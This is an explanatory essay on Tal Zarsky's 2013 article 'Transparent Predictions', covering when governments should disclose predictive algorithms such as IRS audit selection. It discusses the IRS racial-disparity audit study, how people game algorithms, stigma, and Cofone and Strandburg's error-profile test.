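# Tal Zarsky's "Transparent Predictions" (2013): when and how governments should disclose predictive algorithms

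## What does the article ask, and what is there to disclose at each stage of a prediction?

Governments use predictive algorithms to decide, for instance, which tax returns to audit or which travellers to question at a border. Such an algorithm searches records of past behaviour for patterns, then uses those patterns to estimate how likely a particular person is to break the law. Agencies tend to keep the workings of these algorithms secret. In *Transparent Predictions* (2013), an article in the University of Illinois Law Review, Tal Zarsky asks what agencies should disclose, and on what grounds.

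Zarsky is dean and professor of law at the University of Haifa in Israel. His doctorate at Columbia was already about data mining, according to the University of Haifa's page *Tal Zarsky*.

His main examples come from federal income tax and law enforcement. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) cannot audit everyone, so it has to choose whom to audit. Houser and Sanders (2017), in *The Use of Big Data Analytics by the IRS*, explain that it historically looked for arithmetical mistakes and for mismatches between tax returns and the forms that employers and other third parties file. By 2017 it also mined public and commercial data, including social media, and ran pattern-recognition algorithms on the resulting taxpayer profiles. It was much less forthcoming about how those profiles affected its choice of audits.

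Zarsky published a companion chapter in the same year, *Transparency in Data Mining* (2013), in *Discrimination and Privacy in the Information Society*, edited by Custers, Calders and colleagues. In it he discusses a system that the US Department of Homeland Security was developing to score the risk posed by individual travellers at airports. A high score would delay most people by a few minutes, but in the rarest cases they would be refused travel or detained. He also discusses Total Information Awareness, a Defense Department project that was to mine public and personal records for signs of terrorism. Congress halted it after a public outcry, which Zarsky thinks the project's secrecy helped to cause. Ramasastry (2004), in *The Safeguards Needed for Government Data Mining*, pointed out that CAPPS II, a passenger-profiling system that used the same method, was still going ahead.

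Critics of all these programmes complained about a lack of transparency. Zarsky starts from the point that they did not all mean the same thing by it, and that their reasons for wanting it sometimes conflict. So the article analyses the subject before recommending anything. After an introduction, Part II describes predictive modeling and separates what the technology does from what people do. Part III follows the information through the process and looks at ways of disclosing it. Part IV covers the reasons for disclosure, and Part V the reasons against it. Part VI proposes a policy, and Part VII discusses the risks that even full transparency would not remove.

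### How data mining works, and where people still decide

Data mining, unlike an ordinary database query, automatically searches large datasets for patterns that nobody specified in advance. In an early article, *Mine Your Own Business!* (2002–03), Zarsky adopted a standard computer science definition that requires the patterns to be valid, novel, potentially useful and "ultimately understandable", and he singled out novelty as the essential part. Ten years later, in the companion chapter, he quoted the same definition but called the requirement that patterns be understandable open to debate. Much of the trouble with disclosure comes from that requirement.

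Making a prediction starts with assembling data. In Zarsky's example, a large bank may hold a customer's loans, current account and life insurance in separate databases. It has to join them, add any data it has bought from outside, and remove or neutralise entries that look unreliable. A government agency does the same with its own files. Someone must choose which databases to join and decide when two records belong to the same person. Matching records is difficult when names repeat and addresses go out of date, and Zarsky cites research that attributes a large share of data mining errors to this step.

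Next, software looks for patterns. One common technique, described in de Laat's *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (2017), is to build a decision tree. The program starts with past cases whose outcome is known, such as audited returns, and splits them in two by whichever attribute best separates evaders from honest filers. It then splits each group again, and so on. The best split is the one that lowers entropy most, with each new group weighted by its size. If a share *p* of a group are evaders, the group's entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1−*p*) log₂(1−*p*), which is zero when the group is all evaders or all honest filers and highest when it is half and half. If nothing stops it, the program keeps splitting until it has fitted every quirk of the old cases and predicts new ones badly. Analysts therefore hold some cases back, perhaps a fifth, and stop the splitting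 when errors on those cases begin to rise.

People make decisions throughout the process. They set the parameters of the search, define which events are worth analysing, and later discard patterns they consider random, wrong or trivial. Zarsky warns that these decisions give analysts ample room to let their ideology influence a process that looks automatic.

They also have to decide how much error to accept, and of which kind. The system can wrongly flag a person (a false positive) or wrongly pass one over (a false negative). Loosening the criteria usually produces more false positives and fewer false negatives. Rubinstein, Lee and Schwartz, writing about counter-terrorism in the University of Chicago Law Review, point out that a false positive can put an innocent person on a watch list or in detention. But where offenders are rare, a program that minimises total mistakes may flag almost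 nobody, so de Laat says modelers must count a missed offender as worse than a false alarm. Deciding how much worse is a policy judgment, and Zarsky notes that agencies rarely publish such judgments.

Another question is whether anyone must be able to explain the results. A process is interpretable if a person can explain why it produced a result in terms that another person can understand. An agency can require this, in which case its analysts must work through the statistical output and identify which factors correlate with higher risk. It can also require a theory of causation, which explains why those factors correlate with higher risk. The article's example is a passenger who buys a one-way airline ticket in cash. It is easy to think of a reason why a bomber might do this, though the reason may be false. For other correlations, finding even a plausible explanation takes research.

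These two demands are better treated separately, because people may be able to see from a model that those who file late and claim round-number deductions get high scores, yet not know why. Danaher (2014), in *Big Data, Predictive Algorithms and the Virtues of Transparency (Part One)*, a commentary on the article, treats the two demands as one.

Both demands have drawbacks. Interpretable models have to be simpler, and Zarsky accepts that simpler models are less accurate. De Laat explains that anyone can follow a single decision tree from top to bottom, but more accurate methods combine the votes of hundreds of trees, so no single tree explains the outcome. But an analyst who has to make sense of a pattern may notice that it is a fluke, so interpretability also works as quality control. An agency that builds an opaque model has already limited how transparent it can be before anyone requests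 a document.

### What disclosure means at each stage

The article divides prediction into three stages, which Danaher labels collection, analysis and usage. The first assembles the data, the second derives patterns and predictions from them, and in the third officials act on the results. An agency can also disclose only that a system exists, without describing any of these stages. The US Treasury now publishes an inventory of its uses of AI, with sixty entries for the IRS according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. Such an inventory is useful mainly because people cannot ask about a system they have never heard of.

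At the collection stage, an agency can disclose what kinds of data it uses and which datasets they come from. Zarsky sees little social risk in this, so long as the agency may leave out datasets that are themselves secret. The agency can also publish the protocols its analysts follow when they match records, but Zarsky notes that clear protocols may not exist. A duty to disclose them would then require the agency to write them, keep them current and make staff follow them. The most demanding form of disclosure gives people access to the data themselves, a right that only some people have, and only in some contexts.

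At the analysis stage, the agency can name the commercial software it uses or, if it had its own written, release the source code. This may reveal little. The code of a learning program describes how it learns, but the resulting model also depends on the data, so a reader who has only the code cannot reconstruct the model. The human decisions at this stage are easier to convey, such as what rate of false positives the agency accepted and how strange a correlation could be before analysts refused to rely on it. The agency could explain each decision in a sentence or two, and people could dispute it without reading code.

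When people call for transparency, most have the usage stage in mind. Disclosure at this stage covers the predictive model, what officials do with its output, and how often it is right. Governments are most reluctant to disclose this information. The IRS, for example, does not share the details of the algorithm that picks returns for audit.

Even a government willing to disclose a profile may have none to publish. A profile in the older sense is a list of traits, which can be printed. Zarsky argues in the chapter that advanced data mining involves a continuing process of learning rather than a static profile. The algorithm may rely on a rule with many interacting factors, or on clusters of traits with blurred and shifting borders. De Laat adds that operators increasingly update their models as new data arrive, so any interpretation has to change too. A government could still publish a snapshot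 of the algorithm as of a given date. An expert might learn a good deal from it, but a taxpayer would probably learn very little, and it might be out of date by the time she read it.

This is why Zarsky thinks that transparency can oblige a government to produce new information as well as hand over what it already has. Somebody has to study the causes to explain to the public why certain factors predict evasion, and measure the effects to find out whether the model treats a minority unfairly, perhaps through a proxy (an observable feature, such as a postcode, that stands in for something else). In a study done after the article, a team of academics and Treasury economists found that Black taxpayers receive audit notices at least 2.9 times as often as other taxpayers, as Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* reports. The researchers thought the disparity was unlikely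 to be intentional, so a request for existing documents could easily miss it.

The article's scheme has three stages, but in the chapter Zarsky gives this follow-up work its own fourth segment, feedback. It covers the false positives, false negatives and any discrimination found once the model is in use. Danaher's account of the article puts measured accuracy under usage instead. The difference is partly one of classification, but a separate segment is useful because an agency can publish its whole model and never check how well it works. Zarsky knew of no rule that required such feedback studies. The closest he found was the civil liberties impact assessment, which an office within Homeland Security sometimes has to write. It covers a programme's effects on minorities and whether some alternative would do less harm.

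### Who gets to see it

The article also distinguishes several audiences for disclosure. De Laat, citing it, lists other branches of government, outside bodies such as expert panels and non-governmental organisations, the individuals a decision affects, and the public at large. Danaher interprets the article as saying that a wider audience makes a process more transparent, but that privacy or another important goal can justify a narrower one.

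Different audiences can use different information. Source code is useful to an expert panel and hardly anyone else. A person who has been singled out wants to see her own records and the reasons in her own case, neither of which should go to the public. Error rates are useful to everyone. Whether the algorithm should be transparent is therefore a dozen or so smaller questions, one for each pairing of a stage with an audience, and a government can sensibly answer them differently. For example, it might show an inspector the entire model but tell the public only how accurate it is, perhaps because it fears that tax cheats would study any further details.

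### A worked example

An example with invented numbers helps distinguish the stages. Suppose a tax agency receives 1,000,000 returns, 1% of which understate income. Its model catches 90% of the evaders and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaders | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest filers | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

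Of the 58,500 people whom the model flags, 9,000 (about 15%) are evaders, and the rest have done nothing wrong. The model is still useful to the agency, because the same number of random audits would find only about 585 evaders. However, it classifies about 95% of returns correctly, which is less than the 99% an official would get right by declaring everybody honest.

One of the 58,500 returns might belong to an honest café owner. If the agency discloses its collection stage, she learns that it combined her return with bank records and with a broker's business data. If she can also see her own file, she may notice that it includes the account of another woman with the same name.

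If the agency discloses the analysis stage, she learns which software it used and that it tolerates a false-positive rate of 5%. This rate means that an honest filer has a one-in-twenty chance of being flagged, not that 95% of flagged people are guilty. To work out the share who are guilty, she would also need to know how common evasion is and how much of it the model catches. She would also learn that someone could have chosen a different setting. A stricter one might catch 70% of evaders and flag only 1% of honest filers. It would miss 2,000 more evaders and flag 39,600 fewer honest people, and about 41% of those it flagged would be guilty.

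At the usage stage, if the model is interpretable, the taxpayer finds out what raised her score, such as a high share of cash sales together with a sudden drop in reported income. She also finds out whether a flag leads straight to an audit or an official looks at the return first.

She can learn the 9,000 and the 49,500 only from feedback, because the agency can't count them until it has done the audits. The 1,000 evaders the model missed are even harder to count, because an agency that audits only flagged returns never finds them. To estimate their number, it would have to audit some of the returns the model didn't flag. A random sample of 10,000 of those would turn up about eleven evaders.

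## Why disclose, and which stages does each reason reach?

The simplest argument for disclosure is that a democratic government owes its citizens openness about everything it does. Zarsky notes, in the volume he edited with Custers and colleagues, that scholars trace this idea back to Locke, Kant and Madison. Open government informs public debate, helps voters decide and gives people grounds to trust officials. He accepts that openness should therefore be the default. But a tax agency can't work out from a general right to know whether it should publish its list of databases, its source code or its error rates, and it can't weigh that right against the drawbacks of disclosure.

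Zarsky therefore looks for narrower reasons, each based on some good that disclosure would do. In *Transparent Predictions* he discusses four: disclosure can make government more efficient, bring in outside help through crowdsourcing, protect privacy and respect autonomy. In the companion chapter he works out how far each of the four applies at each stage.

### Shame and political pressure

Officials who expect the public to learn what they do may be less likely to act with bias, carelessness or incompetence. They may also be less likely to take a tool built to find terrorists and use it to find parents who owe child support. Zarsky separates this effect from accountability, an official's duty to answer for her actions. An internal inspector can hold officials to account without publishing anything, so anyone who wants to open the records to the whole public has to explain what publicity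 adds.

Zarsky finds two explanations in the work of the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who drew them from Louis Brandeis, an American jurist famous for advocating publicity. One is shame, and the other is pressure from markets or voters. The chapter works out the conditions only for shame, although Zarsky says an analysis of market forces would give similar results.

Shame works only if the public takes an interest. A few experts are enough to start with, since they can pass on their findings to a wider audience, but the story must be simple enough to tell. A questionable choice of data makes a good story, unlike a questionable method of matching records.

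Shaming also works only if the officials responsible feel it. In data mining, junior analysts and IT staff make many of the important decisions. The public may never connect these employees with the result, and they may have changed jobs by the time a mistake comes to light.

Finally, the officials must have broken a norm that people already accept. Sloppy work and reliance on race both break such norms. But people haven't agreed on how many honest taxpayers an agency may flag for each evader it catches, so an official who tolerates a false-positive rate of 5% has no obvious reason to be ashamed.

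Zarsky is not quite consistent about false positives. He puts them in a "gray area" where shame may fail, but later in the chapter he expects that publishing how an agency balances accuracy against security would be an effective check on that balance. Both claims can be true if the check comes from voters, who can demand a lower error rate without thinking that anyone has misbehaved. In that case, political pressure, which he left for later work, matters more than shame for many of the decisions he cares about.

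It has its own drawback, which Danaher calls populism. Officials who answer to the public may give in to its prejudices and avoid building a fairer algorithm because it would be unpopular. Danaher also expects public attention to be uneven. People will want to know what data the IRS mines because they fear an audit, but many ignore corporate data mining because it seems to do them little harm.

### Outside expertise

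Disclosure can also improve a model by letting outsiders work on it. There is more expertise, time and attention outside any one agency than inside it. Zarsky compares the possible result to open-source software and other projects built by large numbers of volunteers. He expects enough people to help, whether out of altruism, as a hobby or as part of their academic research.

Outsiders could comment on almost any part of the process, from the way an agency joins its databases to its theories of why people cheat. Zarsky thinks they would be most useful at the analysis stage, where the gap between the agency's knowledge and that of outside experts is widest. They could read the code and check that it does what the agency says. Governments have let outsiders see almost nothing of this stage.

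The argument assumes that the outsiders want the model to succeed. In the second part of his commentary, published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Danaher points out that many people don't want to pay their taxes, and some of them could sabotage an algorithm. To address this risk, Zarsky proposes showing the details only to selected experts. Danaher finds this banal because agencies already do it, and it doesn't always work. Edward Snowden, who leaked the US National Security Agency's secrets, was a vetted contractor.

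### The IRS audit study

The study that found racial disparities in IRS audits is a good test of both arguments. According to Stanford HAI, people had long wondered whether audits were fair, but this was hard to study because tax returns are private and the IRS keeps its selection methods confidential. On his first day in office, President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess how their programmes affected racial equity. Treasury economists then gave a Stanford team access to anonymised returns.

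In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) analysed about 148 million returns for 2014 and some 780,000 audits. The IRS does not record race, so they used first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability *b* that each taxpayer was Black. They estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways.

One method counts a person with a 70% probability of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. If *Y* is 1 for an audited return and 0 for any other, the gap is

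Σ*bY* / Σ*b* − Σ(1−*b*)*Y* / Σ(1−*b*).

This figure is probably too low, because some of each group's audits are counted in the other group's total. The other method fits a straight line to *Y* against *b* and takes its slope as the gap. That figure is probably too high, because names and neighbourhoods also reflect income and other things that affect audits. The true gap should lie between the two. The researchers checked this on about 2.5 million North Carolina taxpayers whom they could match to voter records that list race.

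The estimated audit rate for Black taxpayers is 2.9 times that of everyone else under the first method and 4.7 times under the second. Given an overall audit rate of 0.54%, that means roughly 12 to 17 audits per 1,000 Black taxpayers and about 4 per 1,000 others. Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. Black taxpayers claim the credit more often, which explains only part of the gap, because Black claimants were also 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants.

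To find out why, the researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers to simulate different ways of choosing whom to audit. Algorithms designed to find overclaimed credits selected Black claimants at higher rates than other claimants, while those designed to find the largest total of unreported tax selected them at lower rates. The worst underreporters, who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, were disproportionately not Black. Much of the disparity therefore came from a policy decision about which kind of error to pursue.

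The IRS publicly reports that its main programme for auditing EITC claimants looks for overclaimed credits, but nobody could tell how the programme affected Black taxpayers until researchers measured it. In this case, transparency depended on new research, as Zarsky had argued.

The finding met his conditions for shame unusually well. It was easy to repeat, it concerned race, and it could be traced to a recognisable agency with a named head. Within weeks, Bloomberg Law's *Study on Racial Disparities in Audits Fuels Push for IRS Fix* (2023) described a campaign by Democratic lawmakers, professors and others. That May, the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, answered a request from the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee. He wrote that he was deeply concerned, and that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that it might be auditing Black taxpayers at higher rates than their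 share of the population would suggest. In a second letter that September, the IRS (2023) promised substantially fewer audits focused on the EITC and similar credits. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and was testing two other ways of selecting cases.

Pressure from the Senate explains some of this, but not all of it. The president's order had started the research before there was anything to be embarrassed about, and the IRS was already using new money from Congress to pursue wealthy taxpayers. Personal shame explains little, because Werfel had inherited the system and had been commissioner for only about six months by September.

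The pressure also changed the IRS's promises faster than it changed the algorithm. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) confirmed in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) that these audits had decreased, but found that the IRS still had to define its process for mitigating racial disparity. The IRS had built and tested two new selection models, but TIGTA noted that results were not yet available. In September 2026, Hood reported in *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that audits still fell overwhelmingly on those two groups. The same month, Cohn reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the IRS had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

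The study is encouraging as a test of crowdsourcing, although it involved a research team rather than the public. The IRS explained its selection methods to members of the team but did not let them publish details that would help taxpayers avoid an audit. Treasury economists handled the steps that required people's names. The outside researchers also went beyond criticism and showed what a different objective would do.

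Auditors have found other problems that would never have caused a scandal. GAO, Congress's audit office, noticed that the IRS plans future audits using the results of past ones, including those in which the taxpayer never replied. The agency could therefore end up selecting the kinds of people who do not answer letters, whether or not they owe anything. IRS officials said their own research had found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. Spotting a flaw like this requires access to the system and some patience.

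Danaher argues that Zarsky never clearly separates fairness from crowdsourcing, since both could just be ways of getting better outcomes. (De Laat later grouped all four reasons under accountability.) The IRS case partly supports Danaher, because one piece of research served both purposes. But the distinction still helps in deciding who should see what, since the researchers needed millions of tax returns and the rules for selecting them, while the public needed only one ratio.

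### Control over personal data

Zarsky's privacy argument rests on the idea that people should control information about themselves, which European law largely reflects and American law partly does. This idea implies that an agency should tell people when it collects their data and how it will use the data. Normally only the person concerned has a right to this notice, but predictive systems use data about almost everyone, so Zarsky thinks the agency would have to notify the whole public.

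The argument is strongest at the collection stage. It may extend to some of the analysis, because European law also requires organisations to state the purposes for which they will use personal data. Zarsky doubts it goes further. He says people hand over their data to companies so readily that it is hard to maintain that they keep a right to control every later use, though he admits that European lawyers see this differently. Even a broad right of control would not oblige an agency to study its error rates or explain why certain traits predict evasion.

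His appeal to commercial habits is weak here. In another chapter of the same book, he stresses that a government can collect personal information without consent and often without people's knowledge. A shopper chooses to give a store her address for a discount, but she has to file a tax return, so we can't infer much from her behaviour as a customer about what control she would want over her tax information.

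Danaher makes a more basic objection that notice does not protect privacy unless people can also tell the agency to stop. A tax agency could hardly offer that, because evaders would opt out. But it could let people correct their records, and notice would help them do so. The café owner can have another woman's bank account removed from her file only if she knows it is there.

### Reasons for the person affected

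According to the argument from autonomy, a person harmed by a prediction has a right to know why the algorithm singled her out, whether or not her data helped to build the model. Telling her the reason treats her with respect and lets her object if it is wrong. Zarsky connects this argument with due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, though he also cites the legal scholar Daniel Steinbock, who would require some notice as a matter of dignity even where the Constitution does not. Danaher restates the argument in terms of legitimacy, saying that a government may coerce people only through procedures they can understand.

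The autonomy argument applies most directly at the usage stage, where the reasons for a decision are found. But a long string of parameters is not much of a reason. It might reassure a taxpayer that nobody had confused her with someone else, but she could still find the result arbitrary. Zarsky concludes that respect for autonomy probably requires an interpretable process, and perhaps a theory of causation. Autonomy also supports publishing feedback, because a person who has to put up with an audit is entitled to know that the system generally works and does not discriminate. He thinks the case for telling her about the analysis is weaker.

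Only a small part of the population can make this claim, but Zarsky uses it to argue for disclosure to everybody. People who have had a bad experience will post what they learned online, and others will piece the fragments together, perhaps wrongly. The public might come to believe that an agency discriminates when it does not, so the agency would do better to publish the full information itself. This argument is convincing for general facts, such as error rates or effects on minorities. It is less convincing for the reasons in individual cases, since an agency worried about leaks could instead tell each person as little as possible.

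The table shows how far Zarsky thinks each reason goes. It follows the companion chapter's four stages.

| Reason | Collection | Analysis | Usage | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair and efficient government | Strong for the choice of data, weak for matching records | Weak for technique, strong for tolerated error | Strong for discrimination, weak for inner workings | Strong |
| Crowdsourcing | Useful on technical questions | Strongest here | Weak | Some use |
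| Privacy as control | Strong for a person's own data | Partial | Very weak | Very weak |
| Autonomy of the person affected | Very weak | Weak to moderate | Strong, if the model is interpretable | Strong |

### Can an agency give reasons for an opaque model?

Danaher suspects that agencies will not accept a rule requiring interpretable models. They want accuracy, and if complicated models predict better, the pressure to use them may be too great for the rule to survive politically.

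The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that Zarsky accepts. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions...* (2019), she argued that when data consist of meaningful, well-defined features, simple models often perform about as well as complicated ones. Much of what a tax agency knows takes this form, such as wages, deductions and the number of children claimed. An agency that says it needs an opaque model could therefore reasonably be asked to build a simple one too and publish the difference in accuracy. A small difference would largely remove Danaher's political obstacle, and a large one would at least let people know how much accuracy they would lose by requiring a model that can be explained.

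American law may not require a full explanation of how an algorithm works. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), Coglianese and Lehr distinguish "fishbowl transparency", which lets the public see what the government is doing, from "reasoned transparency", which requires the government to explain why. Opaque models are mainly a problem for reasoned transparency. But they conclude that neither principle comes close to requiring total transparency, and that an agency can meet its duty to give reasons by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. They also expect new techniques to make complicated models easier to explain.

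This conclusion concerns what the law demands, so it does not refute Zarsky's argument about what people deserve. How much the algorithm decides also matters. Coglianese and Lehr list selecting tax returns among the uses in which humans keep complete control over the final action. But according to Elzayn and colleagues, about three-quarters of the EITC returns audited in 2014 came from a programme that selects them without manual review. Around two-thirds of EITC audits take place before the IRS pays the refund, which it holds until the audit is over. If the claimant does not reply in time, the IRS generally disallows the claim.

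A claimant can lose her refund after her return is automatically selected and a letter goes unanswered. If the IRS explained the programme's purpose, she would learn that it was looking for overclaimed credits, but not what in her return had caused the flag or whether it was a mistake she could have corrected.

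## When do gaming, stigma and other harms justify secrecy?

If the IRS told that claimant what triggered the flag, people who cheat would find out too. Part V of *Transparent Predictions* covers this and other objections to disclosure. It argues that disclosure can undermine government policy and authority and create harmful stereotypes.

Disclosure undermines policy mainly by letting people game the algorithm, which means changing their behaviour or data to get a better result than they deserve. In the third part of his commentary, Danaher compares this to the polygraph, which people could confound with breathing techniques and muscle clenches once they knew how it worked. He adds that this objection to disclosure assumes the government has a legitimate aim, because thwarting an illegitimate one would do no harm.

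### What an evader could learn

A list of the agency's datasets may help an evader keep her income out of them if they are few and simple enough to understand, but she can't do much with the list if the datasets are vast. Source code would help only a few experts. Zarsky thinks an evader would gain most from knowing which proxies the agency uses, and he distinguishes three kinds.

Some proxies are themselves illegal acts. Suppose an agency finds that businesses without a proper licence are likely to hide income. Publishing this might persuade some of them to get a licence, which is good in itself. But a careful evader would get one too, to avoid being caught for the more serious offence of hiding income.

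Other proxies are neutral or even admirable. Danaher gives the example of charitable donations, which might correlate with tax evasion. If the tax agency disclosed this, evaders could stop giving, and honest people who feared an audit might stop too. The agency would lose a useful signal, and charities would lose money.

The remaining proxies are traits that people cannot change, such as age. Nobody can game these, but publishing them may encourage prejudice.

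Secrecy is therefore easiest to defend for neutral and admirable conduct, where disclosure has no obvious side benefit. De Laat's comparison with hotel rankings helps explain why. A hotel owner who learns that a ranking depends on cleanliness will clean the rooms, which is what guests want. But a predictive algorithm uses features that only indicate what the agency cares about, so a person can change those features and go on cheating.

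### Moves and countermoves

In *The Algorithm Game* (2018), the law professor Jane Bambauer and Zarsky treat gaming as a series of moves and countermoves. People can avoid the behaviour an algorithm looks for, alter the information it receives, or deliberately confuse it (obfuscation). The designer can respond by hiding how the algorithm works, collecting more data, making the model more complex, changing it rapidly, or relying on traits that people can't easily alter.

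Other defences against gaming have their own drawbacks, which strengthens the case for secrecy. Collecting more data intrudes further on privacy. A complex or constantly changing model is harder to explain, and one that relies on fixed traits penalises people for things they can't control. An agency that has to publish its proxies might adopt one of these defences instead, and taxpayers could end up worse off.

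The only way to avoid judging people by proxies is to treat them all alike, for example by drawing lots. Nobody can game a random audit, but random audits find far fewer evaders than a good model does. A compromise is to add some randomness to the algorithm, so that no evader can be sure of avoiding an audit.

Bambauer and Zarsky identify four values at stake in gaming: autonomy, accuracy, efficiency and fairness between groups. Gaming gives people some control over how others judge them, but it usually makes the judgments less accurate and wastes effort on both sides. It also favours those who are more willing or able to do it. American law encourages gaming in some areas, for instance by requiring lenders to be open about their decisions, but mostly discourages it in tax by compelling people to supply truthful information. Bambauer and Zarsky don't rank the four values, so their framework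 helps show what an agency gives up by publishing a proxy, but not whether it should publish.

More radically, van den Boom argues in *The right to game AI-systems* that in areas such as insurance, health and welfare, people should have a right to learn how a system works and adjust their behaviour in response. Such a right is appealing for a claimant whom the system keeps flagging by mistake, but much less so for a tax evader, whose unpaid tax everyone else has to cover.

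### When gaming pays

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that people can game an algorithm in only a narrow range of situations, though officials often talk as if any disclosure would lead to gaming. A taxpayer doesn't choose the model or the data that trained it, and she can rarely break into the agency's records to falsify them. Usually she can only change the behaviour those records reflect. If the model combines many features, she may not know which changes would help.

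In a second article, *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), Cofone and Strandburg set out four conditions that must all hold before a disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming. The proxy must fit loosely enough to allow manipulation. People must be able to change the feature, and they must gain more than they lose by changing it. The change must also not make them more deserving of the better result.

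This last condition rules out two responses that they consider desirable. A business might become more honest by starting to keep proper accounts, or an honest person might stop doing something that caused the algorithm to flag her by mistake. The charity example shows that the second response can do harm. An honest donor who stops giving corrects the error in her own case, but the charity loses her donation.

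An example with invented numbers shows how the cost condition works. An evader claims a tax benefit worth $900, to which she is entitled. She learns that claiming it raises her risk of an audit from 1% to 5%, and that an audit would lead to a $10,000 penalty. Giving up the benefit would cut her expected penalty from $500 to $100. She would lose $900 to save $400, so it does not pay. In general, if gaming costs *c*, the penalty is *F*, and the risk of an audit falls from *p*₀ to *p*₁, then gaming pays only if

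*c* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *F*.

With these risks, giving up the benefit would be worthwhile only if the penalty were above $22,500. Someone facing a $100,000 penalty would save $4,000, so the people hiding the most have the most reason to game this proxy. The cost of gaming a proxy matters just as much. If the model looks for deductions in round numbers, an evader can write $1,987 instead of $2,000 for free. The agency could reasonably publish its use of the benefit and keep the round-number check secret.

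The calculation assumes that she knows how much her risk would fall, which she usually wouldn't. But she might not have to work it out alone. Cofone and Strandburg cite research on Uber drivers who worked together online to game the company's system, which Uber then kept updating to close the loopholes. Tax advisers could do the same for their clients.

The formula also gives a different answer for terrorism. Cofone and Strandburg quote the legal scholar William Stuntz, who wrote in 2006 that most criminals are "not too bright" but that the most dangerous terrorists are smart and will use any information they have. A terrorist may sacrifice almost anything for a slightly better chance of getting through, and a single successful attack could be catastrophic. An argument for hiding an airport's risk model therefore shouldn't automatically justify hiding a tax agency's.

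### Stigma

Zarsky's other main objection is that people are bad at interpreting statistics. They may not realise that a correlation holds only for one kind of behaviour. In his example, an algorithm finds that law professors who write about transparency are more likely to evade tax, and the public concludes that they are more likely to commit all sorts of crimes. People may also mistake a fact about a group for a fact about its members. If New Yorkers evade tax more often than others, someone might decide that a particular New Yorker has a dishonest character.

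Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1% of all taxpayers cheat but 2% of florists do. An agency with few auditors might sensibly look more closely at florists. A newspaper could truthfully report that florists are twice as likely to cheat as the average taxpayer, and few readers would work out that 98% of florists are honest.

Data mining can also stigmatise groups that nobody had thought of as groups. Danaher imagines an algorithm that associates terrorism with people whose names end in "y". Unlike many ethnic minorities, these people would have no organisations to defend them.

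Secrecy protects people with a trait the algorithm treats as suspicious from public prejudice, but not from the agency, which still treats them with more suspicion. It also makes it harder for them to organise, because they don't know that they have anything in common. Zarsky mentions public education about statistics as an alternative to secrecy. Danaher likes the idea but expects many governments to find it too expensive and choose secrecy. An agency could at least publish the actual rates alongside any comparison between groups. It could also stop using any trait it would be embarrassed to admit using.

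### Authority, privacy and cost

Disclosure might weaken a government's authority by revealing how often its predictions are wrong. If taxpayers knew that most flagged people are honest, as in the example of the invented tax agency, they might take an audit letter less seriously. This is a poor reason for secrecy, because the agency's authority would then depend on people overestimating its accuracy. Secrecy can also damage authority, as Zarsky thinks it did with Total Information Awareness.

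Privacy is a better reason for secrecy, but a narrower one. De Laat warns that publishing datasets could expose sensitive personal information. That is a strong argument against releasing people's tax records, but it has little bearing on whether the agency should disclose what kinds of records it uses, how its model works or how often it makes mistakes.

Some agencies also say that disclosure would reveal a supplier's trade secrets. The usual justification for trade secrecy is that companies won't invest in new products if competitors can copy them. Cofone and Strandburg point out that this reasoning doesn't apply to a model that an agency builds itself, because the public has already paid for it. A company that builds a model to order can include the cost of development in its price. By their argument, the justification is plausible mainly for products that a company also sells to others.

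Measuring errors also takes work. Cofone and Strandburg reply that designers already hold the data and monitor their models' performance, so they are well placed to estimate the errors. This is a fair reply for errors that show up in test data, but less so for evaders the model misses.

### Testing an agency's claims about gaming

The 2026 article also discusses why officials make these claims. An agency acts on behalf of the public, but the public can't easily see how much effort it puts into getting decisions right. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. Officials may neglect mistakes that nobody notices, or try too hard to avoid the ones that would get them blamed. Disclosure would expose this behavior, so they have a motive to resist it. They can hardly admit to that motive, so they may cite concerns about gaming instead.

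Cofone and Strandburg therefore propose a test that doesn't rely on officials' good faith. An agency would start by publishing its rates of false positives and false negatives, overall and for each significant group, which they call an error profile. It could estimate these rates by reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly or by checking how past decisions turned out. Nobody could use the rates to work out how to avoid a flag, so the agency could not cite gaming as a reason to withhold them.

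What happens next depends on the pattern of errors.

| Pattern of errors | What it suggests about gaming | What the agency should do |
|---|---|---|
| Few of either kind, in every group | The model is probably hard to game | Disclose the details, unless it can explain why the model is unusually fragile |
| Many of both kinds | There is little accuracy to protect | Justify using the model at all, and disclose the details |
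| A moderate number, evenly balanced and similar across groups | People could game the model, but could equally correct its mistakes | Explain why gaming is more likely than correction |
| A moderate number, lopsided or different across groups | Improving the model may matter more than preventing gaming | Justify the pattern or disclose more |

An accurate model is usually hard to game because it measures something closely connected to what the agency wants to know, but there are exceptions. If only gang members use a certain hideout, visiting it is an excellent sign of membership until the gang learns that the police are watching and moves.

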